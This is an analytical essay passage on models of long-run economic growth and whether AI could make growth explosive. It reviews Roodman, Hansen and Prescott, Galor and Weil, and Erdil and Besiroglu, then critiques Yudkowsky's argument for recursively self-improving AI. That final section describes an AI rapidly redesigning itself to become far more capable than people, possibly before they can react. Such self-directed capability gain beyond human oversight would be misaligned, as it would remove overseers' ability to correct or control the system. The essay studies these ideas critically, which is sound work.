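The derivation assumes that population adjusts to technology at once. This is an acceptable simplification while technology improves by a fraction of a percent each century, but it fails as progress speeds up. With α at ⅔, if technology improves by 2% a year, population must grow by 6% a year to keep incomes at subsistence. People can't have and raise children that fast, so incomes start to rise. In Kremer's fuller model, higher incomes at first let more children survive, but beyond some level they lead parents to have fewer. One reason is that raising children takes time, and parents give up more income for that time when wages are high. Oded Galor and David Weil offer another explanation, in which parents choose to have fewer children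 and educate them more.

Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues (2026), in *Earth has surpassed its sustainable human carrying capacity*, compared population with its growth rate for every year since 1800. The growth rate tended to rise as the population grew until 1949, but since 1962 it has tended to fall as the population has grown. IISD, a research institute, reports from UN figures that women now have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990, and that the population will probably peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

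Once population follows its own path, the research equation behaves quite differently. If population grows at a steady rate n, technology settles into growth at the rate

λn / β

This is ordinary exponential growth, in which added researchers only make up for ideas getting harder to find. If n falls to zero, technology growth also slows towards zero. The same equation therefore gives accelerating growth when output can create new researchers, and steady or fading growth when it can't. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones, 1999) presents a related model in which living standards barely rise for thousands of years and then increase dramatically.

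Kremer could cite many studies to support the exception in his theory, that fertility falls as incomes rise. Still, population growth had already been slowing for two decades when he wrote, so it is fair to suspect that the exception was added to rescue a failed prediction. With the exception, the theory no longer implies that hyperbolic growth must continue. Whether growth accelerates again depends on whether something other than births can turn output into researchers.

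### Roodman's random histories

Growth in world output has slowed less than population growth, partly because poorer countries have been catching up. Roodman fits an accelerating curve to output, rather than population, from 10,000 BC to 2019. On his curve, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half, which corresponds to an m of about 1.56.

If growth depends on the size of the economy, a disaster such as the fall of Rome or the Black Death slows later growth as well as shrinking the economy, and a lucky invention does the opposite. A smooth curve leaves out these lasting effects because it treats such events as temporary departures from a fixed path. Roodman therefore uses a method that economists developed for pricing stock options, in which the random change at each moment alters the starting point for the next. The method also suits data points that are 5,000 years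 apart at one end of the series and nine years apart at the other. He also hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible rather than certain.

In Roodman's simulations, chance greatly affects when growth explodes but hardly affects whether it does. He simulated thousands of alternative histories starting from the world economy of 10,000 BC. Growth exploded by 3000 BC in one of them and had still not exploded by AD 5000 in others, and the median year was 1527. When the simulations start from the actual economy of 2019, the median is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the chance that output never explodes is 1 in 10^69.

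That last probability is calculated within the model, and Roodman's own checks show that the model is not quite right. He repeatedly fitted it to the data before a given date and simulated output at that date. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations, and it was surprisingly high again in 1870 and 1913. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. The line to 2047 implies that output would rise about 2.5-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled. The line also implies growth of about 8.5% a year in 2026, more than twice the actual average from 2000 to 2019.

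Roodman also split the economy into its inputs to find the source of the acceleration. Suppose that output equals technology multiplied by a group of ordinary inputs (workers, machines and skills), and that both start at 1. In the first generation, investment adds 1 to each, which doubles both and raises output from 1 to 4. Investment in the next generation is four times as large, so it adds 4 to each. Both rise from 2 to 6, and output rises from 4 to 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second. The standard model of the economist Robert Solow prevents this spiral by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever happens to output.

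Machines also wear out, skills fade and people die. A simple version with m = 2 shows what this does:

dA/dt = kA² − δA

The first term is growth through reinvestment, and the second is loss at a constant rate δ. They balance when A equals δ/k, but this balance is unstable. If A is slightly higher, reinvestment outpaces the losses and A rises, widening the gap until growth explodes. If A is slightly lower, losses exceed reinvestment and A shrinks towards zero. Roodman finds the same in his larger models, which usually explode and otherwise decay, except in the special case of constant growth.

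When Roodman adds a stock of natural resources that production uses up, the economy in the model explodes, exhausts the stock and then collapses. He doesn't treat this as a forecast, because his equations hold the rate of environmental damage fixed, while people might switch to cleaner energy. He takes the model's infinities as a sign that the economy's long-run path is unstable, since the time innovations take to spread would alone keep output finite.

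The date of 2047 deserves less weight than the instability. In Roodman's explosive models, output creates more labour as well as more of the other inputs, but falling birth rates have broken the link between output and labour. A new explosion would need another source of workers, and Roodman thinks AI is the most plausible one.

### AI workers in place of people

If an AI system can do a person's job, a company can turn output into workers by buying hardware and electricity. Richer families tend to have fewer children, but a richer economy has no obvious reason to make fewer AI workers. This would restore the link between output and the number of workers that broke in the twentieth century, without the twenty-year wait for new workers to grow up.

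Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, set out the argument with a production function in which machines supply all the labour:

Y = A · K^γ

K now includes AI workers along with buildings and other equipment. Technology follows the same research equation as before, except that investment takes the place of the number of people. If ideas never improved, doubling K would at best double output. But the extra output also pays for research, so A rises too, and output can more than double. Growth is hyperbolic if

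λ/β + γ > 1

The ratio λ/β, usually written r, measures the returns to research effort. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of 0.32 for the US economy, from work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on how much harder ideas have become to find. At that value, growth would accelerate for any γ above 0.68. Economists usually assume that γ is 1, since a second copy of every factory, machine and AI worker should double output.

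Growth could also be very fast without accelerating. In another of their calculations, Erdil and Besiroglu hold technology constant, so that growth can come only from building more AI workers and equipment. Output still grows by more than 30% a year if

cost of an AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where s is the share of output that the economy invests. They estimate the cost at about $15,000, by dividing a rough figure for the computation that a human brain performs in a year by the computation that a dollar's worth of hardware performs in a year. An investment share of 20% is then enough, which is in line with past rates in Western countries. The weak point is the $15,000, because it assumes that AI software will use computation as efficiently as the brain does. If an AI worker cost ten times as much, even investing the whole of output would only just reach the threshold.

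Both arguments concern AI that can replace people in most or all jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive if world output in some year is at least 30% above its previous peak. That is about ten times the usual growth rate in rich countries today and, if sustained, would double the economy roughly every two years and eight months. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth before 2100 at about even. Tom Davidson used the same threshold in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. By Erdil and Besiroglu's account, he tentatively gave explosive growth a 30% probability this century, provided that sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

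A tenfold acceleration is close to what Hanson got from his model of machine workers, and far less than the two-week doublings he inferred from past growth modes. The growth equations allow more than a tenfold acceleration, since hyperbolic growth has no maximum rate. But they can't show how far growth would accelerate before something outside the equations intervened.

### Land, energy and demand

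Inputs that can't be expanded, or can't be expanded quickly, could limit growth. AI workers need electricity, and factories need sites and metals. If these run short, extra workers will add little. Land was such an input in Kremer's farming economy, yet growth accelerated because new ideas made the same land more productive.

Growth is hyperbolic as long as the share of output due to fixed inputs, 1 − γ, is smaller than r. With r at 0.32, land and natural resources could account for almost a third of income without stopping the acceleration, and their share is much smaller than that in rich countries.

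This reply calls for some caution, for two reasons. First, if r had also been 0.32 in the past, Kremer's farmers would have just missed the condition, since land's share in his example is one third. So either ideas were easier to find then or land mattered less, and we can't assume one value of r holds in every era. Second, the reply assumes that other inputs can gradually replace the scarce one. If nothing can replace electricity, its share of costs will rise as it becomes scarce, and it could then hold back everything else.

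Erdil and Besiroglu mainly answer that people who appeal to such limits rarely calculate where the limits lie. A limit matters here only if it binds early. Ten years of growth at 30% would make the economy about 14 times larger, so a critic has to explain why the available land and energy could not support an economy of that size. That is hard to argue for energy in the long run, because the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface carries thousands of times more energy than people use. A better objection is that power stations might take too long to build. Erdil and Besiroglu find that delays of a few years in putting investment to work would reduce growth only slightly, but they still count land, energy and capital among the bottlenecks that keep them from being confident.

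Demand could also limit growth if people insisted on goods and services from other people. Erdil and Besiroglu think this objection underrates an AI that could replace a person in almost any job. Hanson's model of machine workers also suggests that a modest preference for human service would slow growth only somewhat. Erdil and Besiroglu consider regulation a stronger objection. Governments could prevent explosive growth by restricting AI, but they would probably have to act together and for a long time, while the cost of training AI systems kept falling and any country that abandoned the restrictions stood to gain a great deal.

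## Industrialisation and farming as structural changes

Hanson and Kremer both treat farming and industry as instances of one pattern, which Hanson models as a series of separate growth modes and Kremer as a single feedback loop. Many economists instead explain each transition by its own causes, such as a new production method or a change in how families raise children. If they are right, the size of past speed-ups is a poor guide to the size of the next one.

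### Farms, factories and a threshold

The simplest such model is by the economists Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*. Their economy has two ways of making the same good. Family farms use capital K, labour L and a fixed amount of land T, while factories need no land:

farm output = A_farm · K^0.1 · L^0.6 · T^0.3

factory output = A_factory · K^0.4 · L^0.6

In every 35-year generation, A_farm rises by 3.2% and A_factory by 51.8%. These two rates never change.

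At first, factories are so unproductive that nobody opens one. While everyone farms, the economy is Malthusian. Each 3.2% improvement in farming eventually supports about 11% more people, so output grows by 0.3% a year and income per head doesn't grow at all. Opening a factory becomes profitable when

A_factory > (r/0.4)^0.4 · (w/0.6)^0.6

where w is the wage and r is the cost of renting capital. The right side is what one unit of output would cost to make if A_factory were 1. It stays constant as long as everyone farms, because population growth holds wages down. The left side rises in every generation, so it must eventually overtake the right.

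Workers and capital then move into factories, where a larger population no longer means less land for each worker. Income per head starts to rise, and its growth speeds up to about 2% a year, which doubles income every generation. In Hansen and Prescott's simulation, the move takes three generations, after which farms employ less than 1% of labour and capital.

Output growth therefore jumps without any jump in the rate of invention. Someone who tracked only output would see centuries of slow growth and then a sharp acceleration, even though each technology had improved at a constant rate throughout. Factories don't have to improve faster than farms for the switch to happen. Any steady improvement would eventually get them to the threshold, although slower improvement would delay the switch and lead to slower growth afterwards.

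The model also fits some facts other than output growth. If production comes to depend less on land, the value of land should fall relative to output. US farmland was worth 88% of a year's output in 1870 and 9% in 1990.

The assumption that factory methods improved steadily before anyone used them is harder to believe. At 51.8% a generation, they would have been about 150,000 times less productive a thousand years before the switch, and the model does not explain who was improving them. This problem resembles Roodman's objection that Hanson's industrial mode must have existed in miniature since the Stone Age. It matters less here, because the switch requires only that factory methods eventually become good enough, by whatever path. Hansen and Prescott also allow that bad policy could hold A_factory down and delay the switch, perhaps for ever. They suggest this may be why England industrialised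 before China, even though China may have had more usable knowledge.

### Schooling and smaller families

Hansen and Prescott take the rise and fall of population growth from historical data and do not explain the fall. Galor and Weil (1997), in *Population, Technology, and Growth*, make that fall central to their account of how incomes rose above subsistence.

They build on the economist Theodore Schultz's argument about farming. If methods stay the same for generations, children can learn what they need by watching their parents, and schooling adds little. If methods keep changing, much of what the parents know goes out of date, and schooling helps children judge and use the new ones. Faster technical change therefore raises the return to schooling.

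Parents in the model care about their own consumption and about how much their children will be able to earn in total. They can raise that total by having more children or by educating each child more, and both take time. Once a family is safely above subsistence, it spends a fixed share of its time on children, so

number of children = time spent on all children ÷ (basic time per child + time for schooling)

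Suppose parents spend 30% of their time on children. They can raise six if each child takes 5% of their time without schooling, or three if schooling takes another 5% per child. How parents divide this time depends on how fast technology is changing, not on how rich they are. Below a certain rate of change, they choose no schooling.

Technology, in turn, advances faster when people are better educated and, as in Kremer's loop, when there are more of them. While the population is small, progress is too slow to make schooling worthwhile, and extra output leads to population growth. As the population grows, a second state becomes possible, in which schooling and fast progress sustain each other. The economy still stays in the slow state, because no family gains by educating its children while technology is changing slowly. Eventually the population is large enough that even unschooled people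 produce enough new technology to justify some schooling, and the slow state disappears. Educated children then speed up progress, which makes it worthwhile to give the next generation even more schooling.

As in Kremer's fuller model, population growth first rises with income and then falls. Here it falls because faster progress leads parents to shift more of their time from having children to educating them. More of the growth in output then goes into income per head.

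English history follows roughly this order. Average schooling rose from 2.3 years for people born in 1801–05 to 5.2 for those born in 1852–56 and 9.1 for those born in 1897–1906. Fertility peaked in 1871. Annual births per thousand women aged 15 to 44 then fell from 154 in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the twentieth century. But these figures can't show that faster technical change was the cause. Higher wages for women, for example, would also have made large families more expensive, as Galor and Weil had argued in earlier work.

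### Property rights and whether industry was inevitable

In both of these models, an industrial revolution is inevitable. In Robert Lucas's model, it never begins unless something outside the model raises the return to education. Jones's model falls between these two positions. It combines population growth and research with a measure of property rights, the share of output that goes to inventors. The larger this share, the more time people spend looking for ideas.

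In his simulation, the number of new ideas each year rises 110,000-fold between 25,000 BC and the twentieth century. A larger population accounts for a factor of 108, the help that old discoveries give to new ones for a factor of 4, and better rewards for inventors for the remaining factor of 245. Even if these rewards stay the same, something like an industrial revolution happens for a range of parameter values, but its date varies widely. Without the twentieth-century improvement in property rights, it would have come more than 300 years later.

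The factor of 245 is inferred from population estimates, since nobody has records of what inventors earned in 25,000 BC. Jones chose the changes in inventors' rewards to make the simulated population match those estimates. The factor therefore includes the effect of anything else that made people more inventive, such as the development of scientific methods. His result is better evidence that population growth alone can't explain the timing than that property rights in particular explain it.

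### Combining old goods into new ones

Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, think that industrialisation needed no special cause at all. They describe invention as tinkering. People modify a good they already have, or put several together, as when inventors combined the glider and the internal combustion engine to make the aeroplane. Most attempts fail, but a fixed proportion produce something worth keeping. If M is the number of kinds of goods, then in each period

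increase in M = P · (α₁·M + α₂·pairs + α₃·triples + α₄·sets of four)

Here "pairs" means the number of different pairs that people could form from M goods, and likewise for triples and sets of four. P and the α's set the chance that a combination succeeds, which is lower for larger combinations but doesn't change over time.

The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of goods. Ten goods give 385 combinations of up to four, while a hundred give about 4.1 million. If each combination has a low chance of success, almost nothing seems to happen for thousands of years. Then new goods begin to arrive so quickly that output grows faster than population, and incomes rise.

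This sudden rise differs from the one in Hansen and Prescott's model because it follows a very steep hyperbola with no threshold. Once M is large, sets of four outnumber all the other combinations, so the increase in M is roughly proportional to M⁴. This makes m about 4 in the growth equation, so each doubling takes about an eighth as long as the one before.

Koppl and colleagues regard the start of industry in England as largely an accident. In their model, even theft and confiscation only delay the take-off. They retell a Roman story in which a craftsman showed the emperor a cup of unbreakable glass, and the emperor killed him because the invention would have made gold worthless. Such rulers lower P, but the explosion still comes as long as P stays above zero. Institutions have much more influence in Jones's model, at least over the timing.

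The combinatorial model's match to the rise in world output between AD 1 and 2015 is weak support for it, because Koppl and colleagues chose the parameters to fit that rise and fed in historical population figures that already had the same shape. Population has no effect on invention in their model, so a world with twice as many tinkerers would discover new goods no faster. Nothing in the equation slows growth after the take-off, either. Koppl and colleagues mention von Foerster's failed prediction as a reason for caution and make no forecast.

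### Seasons and the first farmers

Industry arose once and spread from there, so economists have only one original case to explain. Farming offers several, because at least seven unconnected groups of hunter-gatherers invented it between about 12,000 and 5,000 years ago, after some 200,000 years in which nobody had. The change is also puzzling, because the first farmers probably ate less and worked harder than hunter-gatherers. Their skeletons are shorter and show more joint disease.

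In *The Ant and the Grasshopper*, Matranga (2024) argues that stronger seasons caused the shift to farming. Slow shifts in the Earth's orbit had increased the difference between summer and winter. Where food became plentiful in one season and scarce in another, people had more reason to store it, which required them to stay in one place. Settling made it much easier to learn how to grow plants.

In the model, a band can live on a hill, in a valley, or in each for part of the year. The hill provides 1 + σ units of food in July and 1 − σ in December, where σ is the strength of the seasons. The valley provides nothing in July and 1 − σ + v in December, where v is its winter advantage. A band that moves between them eats more in total than one that settles on the hill, but the settled band eats 1 unit in each season if it stores its summer surplus.

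Matranga assumes that a shortage hurts more than an equal surplus helps. More precisely, the band prefers whichever way of life gives the higher product of its July and December food. If v is 0.2 and σ is 0.5, moving provides 1.5 units in July and 0.7 in December. The product is 1.05, above the settled band's 1, so the band keeps moving. If σ rises to 0.6, moving provides 1.6 and 0.6, with a product of 0.96. The band now settles, although it then gets about 9% less food. A small change in climate can thus completely change how people live, even if the new life is poorer on average.

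Climate records and dates of adoption support the link. An extra 8 °C difference between summer and winter temperatures is associated with adopting farming about 1,000 years earlier. Archaeologists have also found the intermediate stage the theory requires. The Natufians in the Middle East settled and stored food before they farmed, and Native Americans in the Pacific Northwest did both without farming. The Pacific Northwest example suggests that the theory explains settlement better than it explains the final step to farming.

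Other researchers attribute farming to the warmer climate after the last ice age, to population growth or to the exhaustion of wild food. Matranga objects that people had lived in warm places near the Equator for tens of thousands of years without inventing it. The seven separate inventions of farming are also hard to reconcile with Hanson's suggestion that a new growth mode starts when the economy reaches a minimum size. The groups that invented it had no contact with one another, so they did not share an economy that could have reached such a size, though a change in climate could have affected them all.

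### What a threshold would mean for AI

If farming began because of stronger seasons and industry because factories became profitable, Hanson's past speed-ups had different causes and can't be averaged as one sample. In Hansen and Prescott's model, the size of the speed-up depends on how much farms rely on land and how quickly each technology improves. A switch to AI would depend on other quantities, and there is no reason to expect them to produce another speed-up of about a hundredfold. Ben Garfinkel concludes in *Does economic history point toward a singularity* that a one-off transition fits the evidence for the industrial revolution at least as well as a long accelerating trend does. A one-off transition gives little reason to expect another at any particular time.

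It also gives little reason to rule one out. The lesson that carries over from these models is that steady progress can hide a threshold, as in Hanson's model of machine workers. An AI system that does a job at ten times the cost of a human worker adds nothing to output. A system that does it at 1.1 times the cost also adds nothing, although employers may then be about to switch to it.

Slow growth in output is therefore weak evidence that no jump is coming. The cost of the new technology relative to the old is a better warning sign because it changes long before output does. However, AI is unlikely to have one threshold for the whole economy. Hansen and Prescott's model economy makes a single good, while real jobs differ in how hard they are to automate, so AI would become cheaper than people at different times in different jobs. Unless those times were close together, total output would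 accelerate more gradually than the model suggests.

### Models fitted after the event

One objection to these models is that economists built them knowing what had happened. Hansen and Prescott chose one rate of improvement to match England before 1800 and the other to match rich countries after the Second World War, and they took the starting date from history. Models based on limited land, family choices, rewards for inventors or combinations of goods can all produce centuries of stagnation followed by rapid growth, so producing that pattern is weak evidence for any one of them. This objection applies less to Matranga's theory, because it also has to explain why some places took up farming earlier than others.

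Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke (2023), in *On the Transition to Sustained Growth*, offer a reply for the industrial models. In their simplified version of Hansen and Prescott's economy, the share of workers in farming falls by a constant percentage each year once the switch has begun. They can therefore take recent figures for farm employment and project them backwards to the year when everyone would have been a farmer:

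starting year = current year − ln(farm share) / growth rate of farm share

For instance, if 2% of workers farm today and the share has been falling by 3.1% a year, the switch away from farming began about 124 years ago. This calculation uses no figures for past output, so Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke can use them to test the estimated dates independently. Employment data from after the Second World War give starting dates of 1812 for the United Kingdom and 1875 for the United States. In both countries, income per head grew faster after the estimated date than before, and its growth kept rising. The date for Japan is 1874, close to the start of its industrialisation under the Meiji government in 1868.

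The method is less accurate on some details. For France, it gives a starting date of 1889, which Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke admit may be decades late. Their figures imply that about 75% of French workers should still have been farming in 1900, but the actual share was 41%. For the United States, the same calculation gives 46%, compared with an actual share of 40%.

They also compare how quickly growth approaches its long-run rate with the speed that farm employment implies. In the model, a fixed fraction of the gap should remain from one year to the next. For the United Kingdom, this fraction is 0.997 based on output and 0.979 based on farm employment. They call these almost equal, but the gap takes about 230 years to halve at the first rate and about 33 at the second. The American figures, 0.977 and 0.969, match better, with halving times of about 30 and 22 years.

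The reply is a reasonable defence of the two-technology model as a rough account of how industrialisation proceeded once it had started, but the model is much less useful for forecasting when it would start. Before the switch, everyone in the model is a farmer, so there is no decline in the farm share to extrapolate. To predict the date, an economist would have had to know how productive factories were, and how quickly they were improving, before anyone had built one.

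## Yudkowsky's case that economic history understates self-improving AI

Economists disagree about why farming and industry began, but in their models inventors' brains stay much the same throughout. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky argues that this makes economic history a poor guide to a machine that can improve its own mind, and that such a machine would probably develop much faster than that history suggests. He offers few equations and fits none of them to data. He argues instead from the absence of such self-improvement in past growth and from the evolution of the human brain.

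### The return on cognitive reinvestment

Cognitive reinvestment means using what an intelligence produces to make that intelligence larger, faster or better designed. Yudkowsky describes the return on it with k, a number from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. (This k is unrelated to the constant in the growth equation.) Yudkowsky uses k only as a metaphor for AI and doesn't try to measure it.

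The time that each round takes matters as much as k. If every round multiplies the total by k, then

doubling time = generation time × ln 2 / ln k

In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, k, the average number of further fissions caused by each fission, was 1.0006. Because 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, the number of neutrons doubled only every two minutes, which was slow enough to control. If k had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI that rewrites its own software can reinvest its gains at once, while an AI that needs a new chip factory must wait years.

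Yudkowsky sets out three scenarios.

| Return | Name | Reason to expect it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| k below 1 | Intelligence fizzle | Each further gain in ability takes exponentially more computation | Human-level AI is possible but hardly worth building |
| k just above 1 | Intelligence combustion | An economy full of intelligent people has grown roughly exponentially | Growth speeds up gradually as AI takes over more work |
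| k far above 1, with short rounds | Intelligence explosion | An AI can improve its own size, speed and design, as people never could | An AI becomes far more capable than people, perhaps before they can react |

In the fizzle scenario, 1,000 units of mental work might add log₂(1,000), or 9.97, units of ability. Reinvesting those units raises the gain only to log₂(1,009.97), or 9.98, and further rounds add almost nothing. Yudkowsky attributes the second scenario roughly to Hanson and defends the third. Separately, he expects the explosion to happen inside a single project.

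A constant k, even a very large one, gives only exponential growth if the rounds stay equally long. Hyperbolic growth requires k to keep rising or the rounds to keep getting shorter.

### Unchanged brains

The central premise is that no past growth curve includes reinvestment in the brain itself. People could use the proceeds of an invention to feed more people or build more machines, but not to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or redesign how the brain works.

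Economies have always been able to add more minds, but Yudkowsky thinks this helps less than making minds larger or faster, and that designing better minds would help most. He argues, for example, that no number of chimpanzees can replace a human scientist. He also cites the chess champion Garry Kasparov's 1999 win against a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet. He later added that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's online discussions, which makes the example much weaker.

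Yudkowsky therefore thinks Hanson's model of an economy of copied human brains leaves out the most important effects. Commenting on a draft, Hanson replied that leaving a factor out of a model doesn't imply that the factor is small. Yudkowsky agreed but thought these particular omissions would predictably make the forecast too low.

The premise is reasonable for the period since farming began. Yudkowsky cites a claim that human genes have changed up to a hundred times faster since then, but much of that change may involve traits such as digesting milk. The premise is less accurate for Hanson's hunting mode, which began two million years ago, because brains grew considerably during that period. Still, that growth came from natural selection rather than from early humans redesigning their own brains.

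A harder problem is that people have found better ways to think without changing their brains. Writing extends memory, computers extend calculation, and science is partly a method for reasoning more reliably. Economic history therefore already includes some reinvestment in thinking. Redesigning the brain might improve thinking far more, but that claim needs its own evidence.

### The Lucas critique and the outside view

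Yudkowsky borrows an argument that the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a relationship called the Phillips curve. This suggested that a government could accept more inflation in return for more jobs. But the pattern came from a period when the US Federal Reserve was trying to restrain inflation. Once it stopped, employers and workers came to expect rising prices, and the relationship shifted. By the 1970s the United States had both high inflation and high unemployment.

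Lucas concluded that a statistical pattern may fail when the conditions behind it change, so economists predicting the effects of a new policy should model the preferences, technology and constraints that produced the pattern. Yudkowsky makes the same point about economic doubling times. Those measurements come from a period when human brains stayed fixed, so a forecast should separate how capable the researchers are from how hard their problems are.

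Hanson favours the outside view, forecasting from similar past cases rather than from the details of the case at hand. Psychologists have good evidence that this works in everyday planning. For example, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they imagine this year's trips.

Yudkowsky accepts this for events that closely resemble earlier ones. But for self-improving AI, people choose different comparisons and get different answers. Hanson compares it with farming and industry, while the futurist Ray Kurzweil compares it with Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. One online commenter grouped it with past beliefs that a new world was coming, none of which had come true. Yudkowsky expects the method to work less well when the new case differs from the old cases more than the old cases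 differ from each other.

The Lucas critique is a good reason to doubt Hanson's extrapolation. However, it can't show that the true figure would be higher, because if the past pattern fails, the figure could also be lower. Yudkowsky admits that people can disagree about causes as easily as about comparisons, but he thinks one can at least examine a proposed cause and check it against evidence.

### Moore's law with computers doing the research

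Kurzweil once showed a graph on which computers kept improving at the same rate after becoming a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Yudkowsky asked him why computers that powerful would still take as long as human engineers to design the next chip. A mind running at a million times human speed would do a year of human thinking in 31 seconds.

Yudkowsky illustrates the point with the same calculation as Solomonoff's, in which the researchers run on the computers they improve. If the first doubling of speed takes 18 months, as it did with human researchers, the next takes 9, then 4.5, and so on, and speed becomes infinite after 36 months. If the researchers moved to faster chips continuously instead of after each doubling, speed A would follow

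dA/dt = (ln 2 / 18) · A²

with t in months, and would reach infinity after only 26 months.

Kurzweil suggested that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as the researchers became more capable. If each doubling of chip power takes f times as much research as the one before, and the researchers work twice as fast, it takes f/2 times as long. If f is 1.2, the doublings take 18 months, 10.8, 6.5 and so on, and the total approaches 45 months. If f is 2, every doubling takes 18 months, as on Kurzweil's graph. Yudkowsky thinks it would be a strange coincidence if difficulty rose sharply just as AI took over the research. He also notes that the chipmaker Intel's investment had grown more slowly than the power of its chips, which suggests that f was below 2.

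But faster thinking may not be enough to speed up the whole process. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* treats Moore's law as an experience curve, in which costs fall as total production rises. Costs then fall exponentially only because production grows exponentially, and researchers who think faster don't automatically build or sell more chips.

Yudkowsky doesn't take the 36 months literally either. Physical limits would stop the curve, and he expects an AI to improve its software or rent existing computers before it waits for new chips. He also thinks better algorithms matter more than speed, since humans didn't come to dominate the planet by having the fastest neurons.

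Experiments could be another limit. Physicists who thought faster would still have to wait for particle accelerators, whereas mathematicians would have little to wait for. Yudkowsky argues that most fields are limited by thinking, because most laboratories close at night while their researchers sleep. This is weak evidence for a very large speed-up, because a laboratory open eight hours a day can only triple its working hours before it needs faster or additional equipment.

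### The argument from hominid brains

Yudkowsky puts more weight on human evolution than on economic history. Natural selection improved hominid brains without foresight. He argues that if each improvement had been much harder to find than the last, progress should have slowed as brains approached the modern human level, and he sees no sign that it did.

**Brains grew despite using a lot of energy.** The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation allowed it to do the same work on 19%. If further thinking had little value, natural selection would favour a smaller brain, leaving more energy for other uses such as the immune system. Hominid brains instead grew about fourfold. Yudkowsky concludes that better wiring had made additional brain tissue more valuable, much as more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on lighting. This growth doesn't show how intelligence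 scales with brain size, because the wiring changed as well. Yudkowsky presented the argument as new to readers when he announced the paper.

The growth in brain size shows that the benefits of a larger brain came to outweigh its drawbacks, but returns could still have been diminishing. Extra brain size could have become more useful than before even as each further increase added less than the last. Richer food could also have made large brains easier to support without any improvement in their wiring. Yudkowsky accepts that the returns may have levelled off recently, since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans.

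**The intervals did not lengthen tenfold.** By Yudkowsky's rough dates, *Australopithecus*, an early hominid, took 3.2 million years to evolve into *Homo erectus*, which took another 1.8 million to evolve into modern humans. If the second step had needed ten times as much evolution, it should have taken 32 million years at the same pace.

This argument depends on the choice of fossils. Biologists didn't choose these species to mark equal steps in intelligence, so the second step may simply have been smaller. Yudkowsky replies that brain size, tools and signs of speech all seem to have advanced steadily or accelerated slightly. But brain size measures the biological resources used for thinking, not how well the brain thought. Tools also reflect culture, which may have been a one-time gain, although Paul Christiano replies that evolution had hardly selected for technological ability before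 then.

He adds that if returns had fallen sharply, rival species should have had time to catch up with humans. But close rivals did exist, including Neanderthals, who nearly matched us in brain size at least, and they died out. The lack of a rival today may therefore be due more to competition than to rising returns.

**Mutations with tiny benefits rarely spread.** Equal periods of time may also conceal unequal amounts of selection. As hominids came to rely on their brains, differences in intelligence probably had more effect on who survived. Yudkowsky thinks this almost certainly happened, but that it can't rescue the idea of collapsing returns. If a new mutation raises fitness by a fraction s in a population of N, then

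chance that it spreads to everyone ≈ 2s

time it takes to spread ≈ 2 ln(N) / s generations

In a population of 100,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading through the population, and takes about 768 generations to do so. A mutation with a thousandth of that advantage has a 0.006% chance and takes about 768,000 generations, longer than the few hundred thousand generations since humans and chimpanzees diverged. If mutations that improved the brain had come to offer so little advantage, human brains would hardly have evolved.

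The formulas set a minimum for how much a mutation helps its carriers reproduce, not for how much it improves their thinking. Yudkowsky concedes that the two can differ. If everyone prefers the cleverest mate, for example, a tiny difference in intelligence can bring a large reproductive advantage. The formulas also leave out how often useful mutations appear, so improvements could have become rarer without becoming smaller. Natural selection can also change a trait by making many existing gene variants slightly more common, without any one of them spreading to everyone.

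Together, these points make it unlikely that evolution needed exponentially more effort for each improvement, but they are much weaker evidence that returns were constant or rising.

### Observers and engineers

Evolving intelligence might also look easier than it was because we can only observe a history that led to us. Intelligence might have failed to evolve on almost every other planet, and those planets would have no one to observe the failure.

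Yudkowsky answers this with a result from Hanson. If many people each have five hours to pick five locks, and each lock would normally take ten hours or more, almost everyone fails. The few who succeed will have spent about equally long on each lock, on average, even if one is ten times harder than another. Very unlikely steps in evolution should therefore appear widely spaced. If there were five such steps in four billion years, the chance that a particular one took less than five million years is about 0.6%. So the development from *Australopithecus* to humans was probably not one of them, although the origin of life or of complex cells could have been.

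This is a good answer to that objection, but it can't show that engineers would find the same steps easy. Yudkowsky expects them to have less trouble than evolution because they can plan ahead. Animals almost never evolved freely rotating wheels because a half-formed wheel is useless, but an engineer can imagine the finished design. He would be astonished if people took 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and then another 90 to match modern humans.

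However, engineering could be easier than evolution at every step and still slow down near the human level, if the early steps were especially easy for engineers. Yudkowsky admits this is possible but considers it improbable without a specific reason. The comparison also assumes that AI would pass through something like the stages of animal evolution, which engineers need not follow.

### Feeding the curve back into itself

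The evolutionary argument has one more step. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collected blog posts from their 2008 dispute and added the transcript of a live debate in 2011. In one post, Yudkowsky compares natural selection with an investor who holds a bond and spends the interest. The investor receives $10 a year, so the total rises linearly. If the investor buys more bonds with the interest, it rises exponentially. Mathematically, this replaces y = f(t) with

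dy/dt = f(y)

Natural selection improved brains from outside, and progress was roughly linear or slightly faster. A self-improving AI would use each gain to find the next, so Yudkowsky predicted that it would either "flatline or FOOM", where "FOOM" means an intelligence explosion. He argued that steady growth at a pace people could follow would require diminishing returns at almost exactly the right rate.

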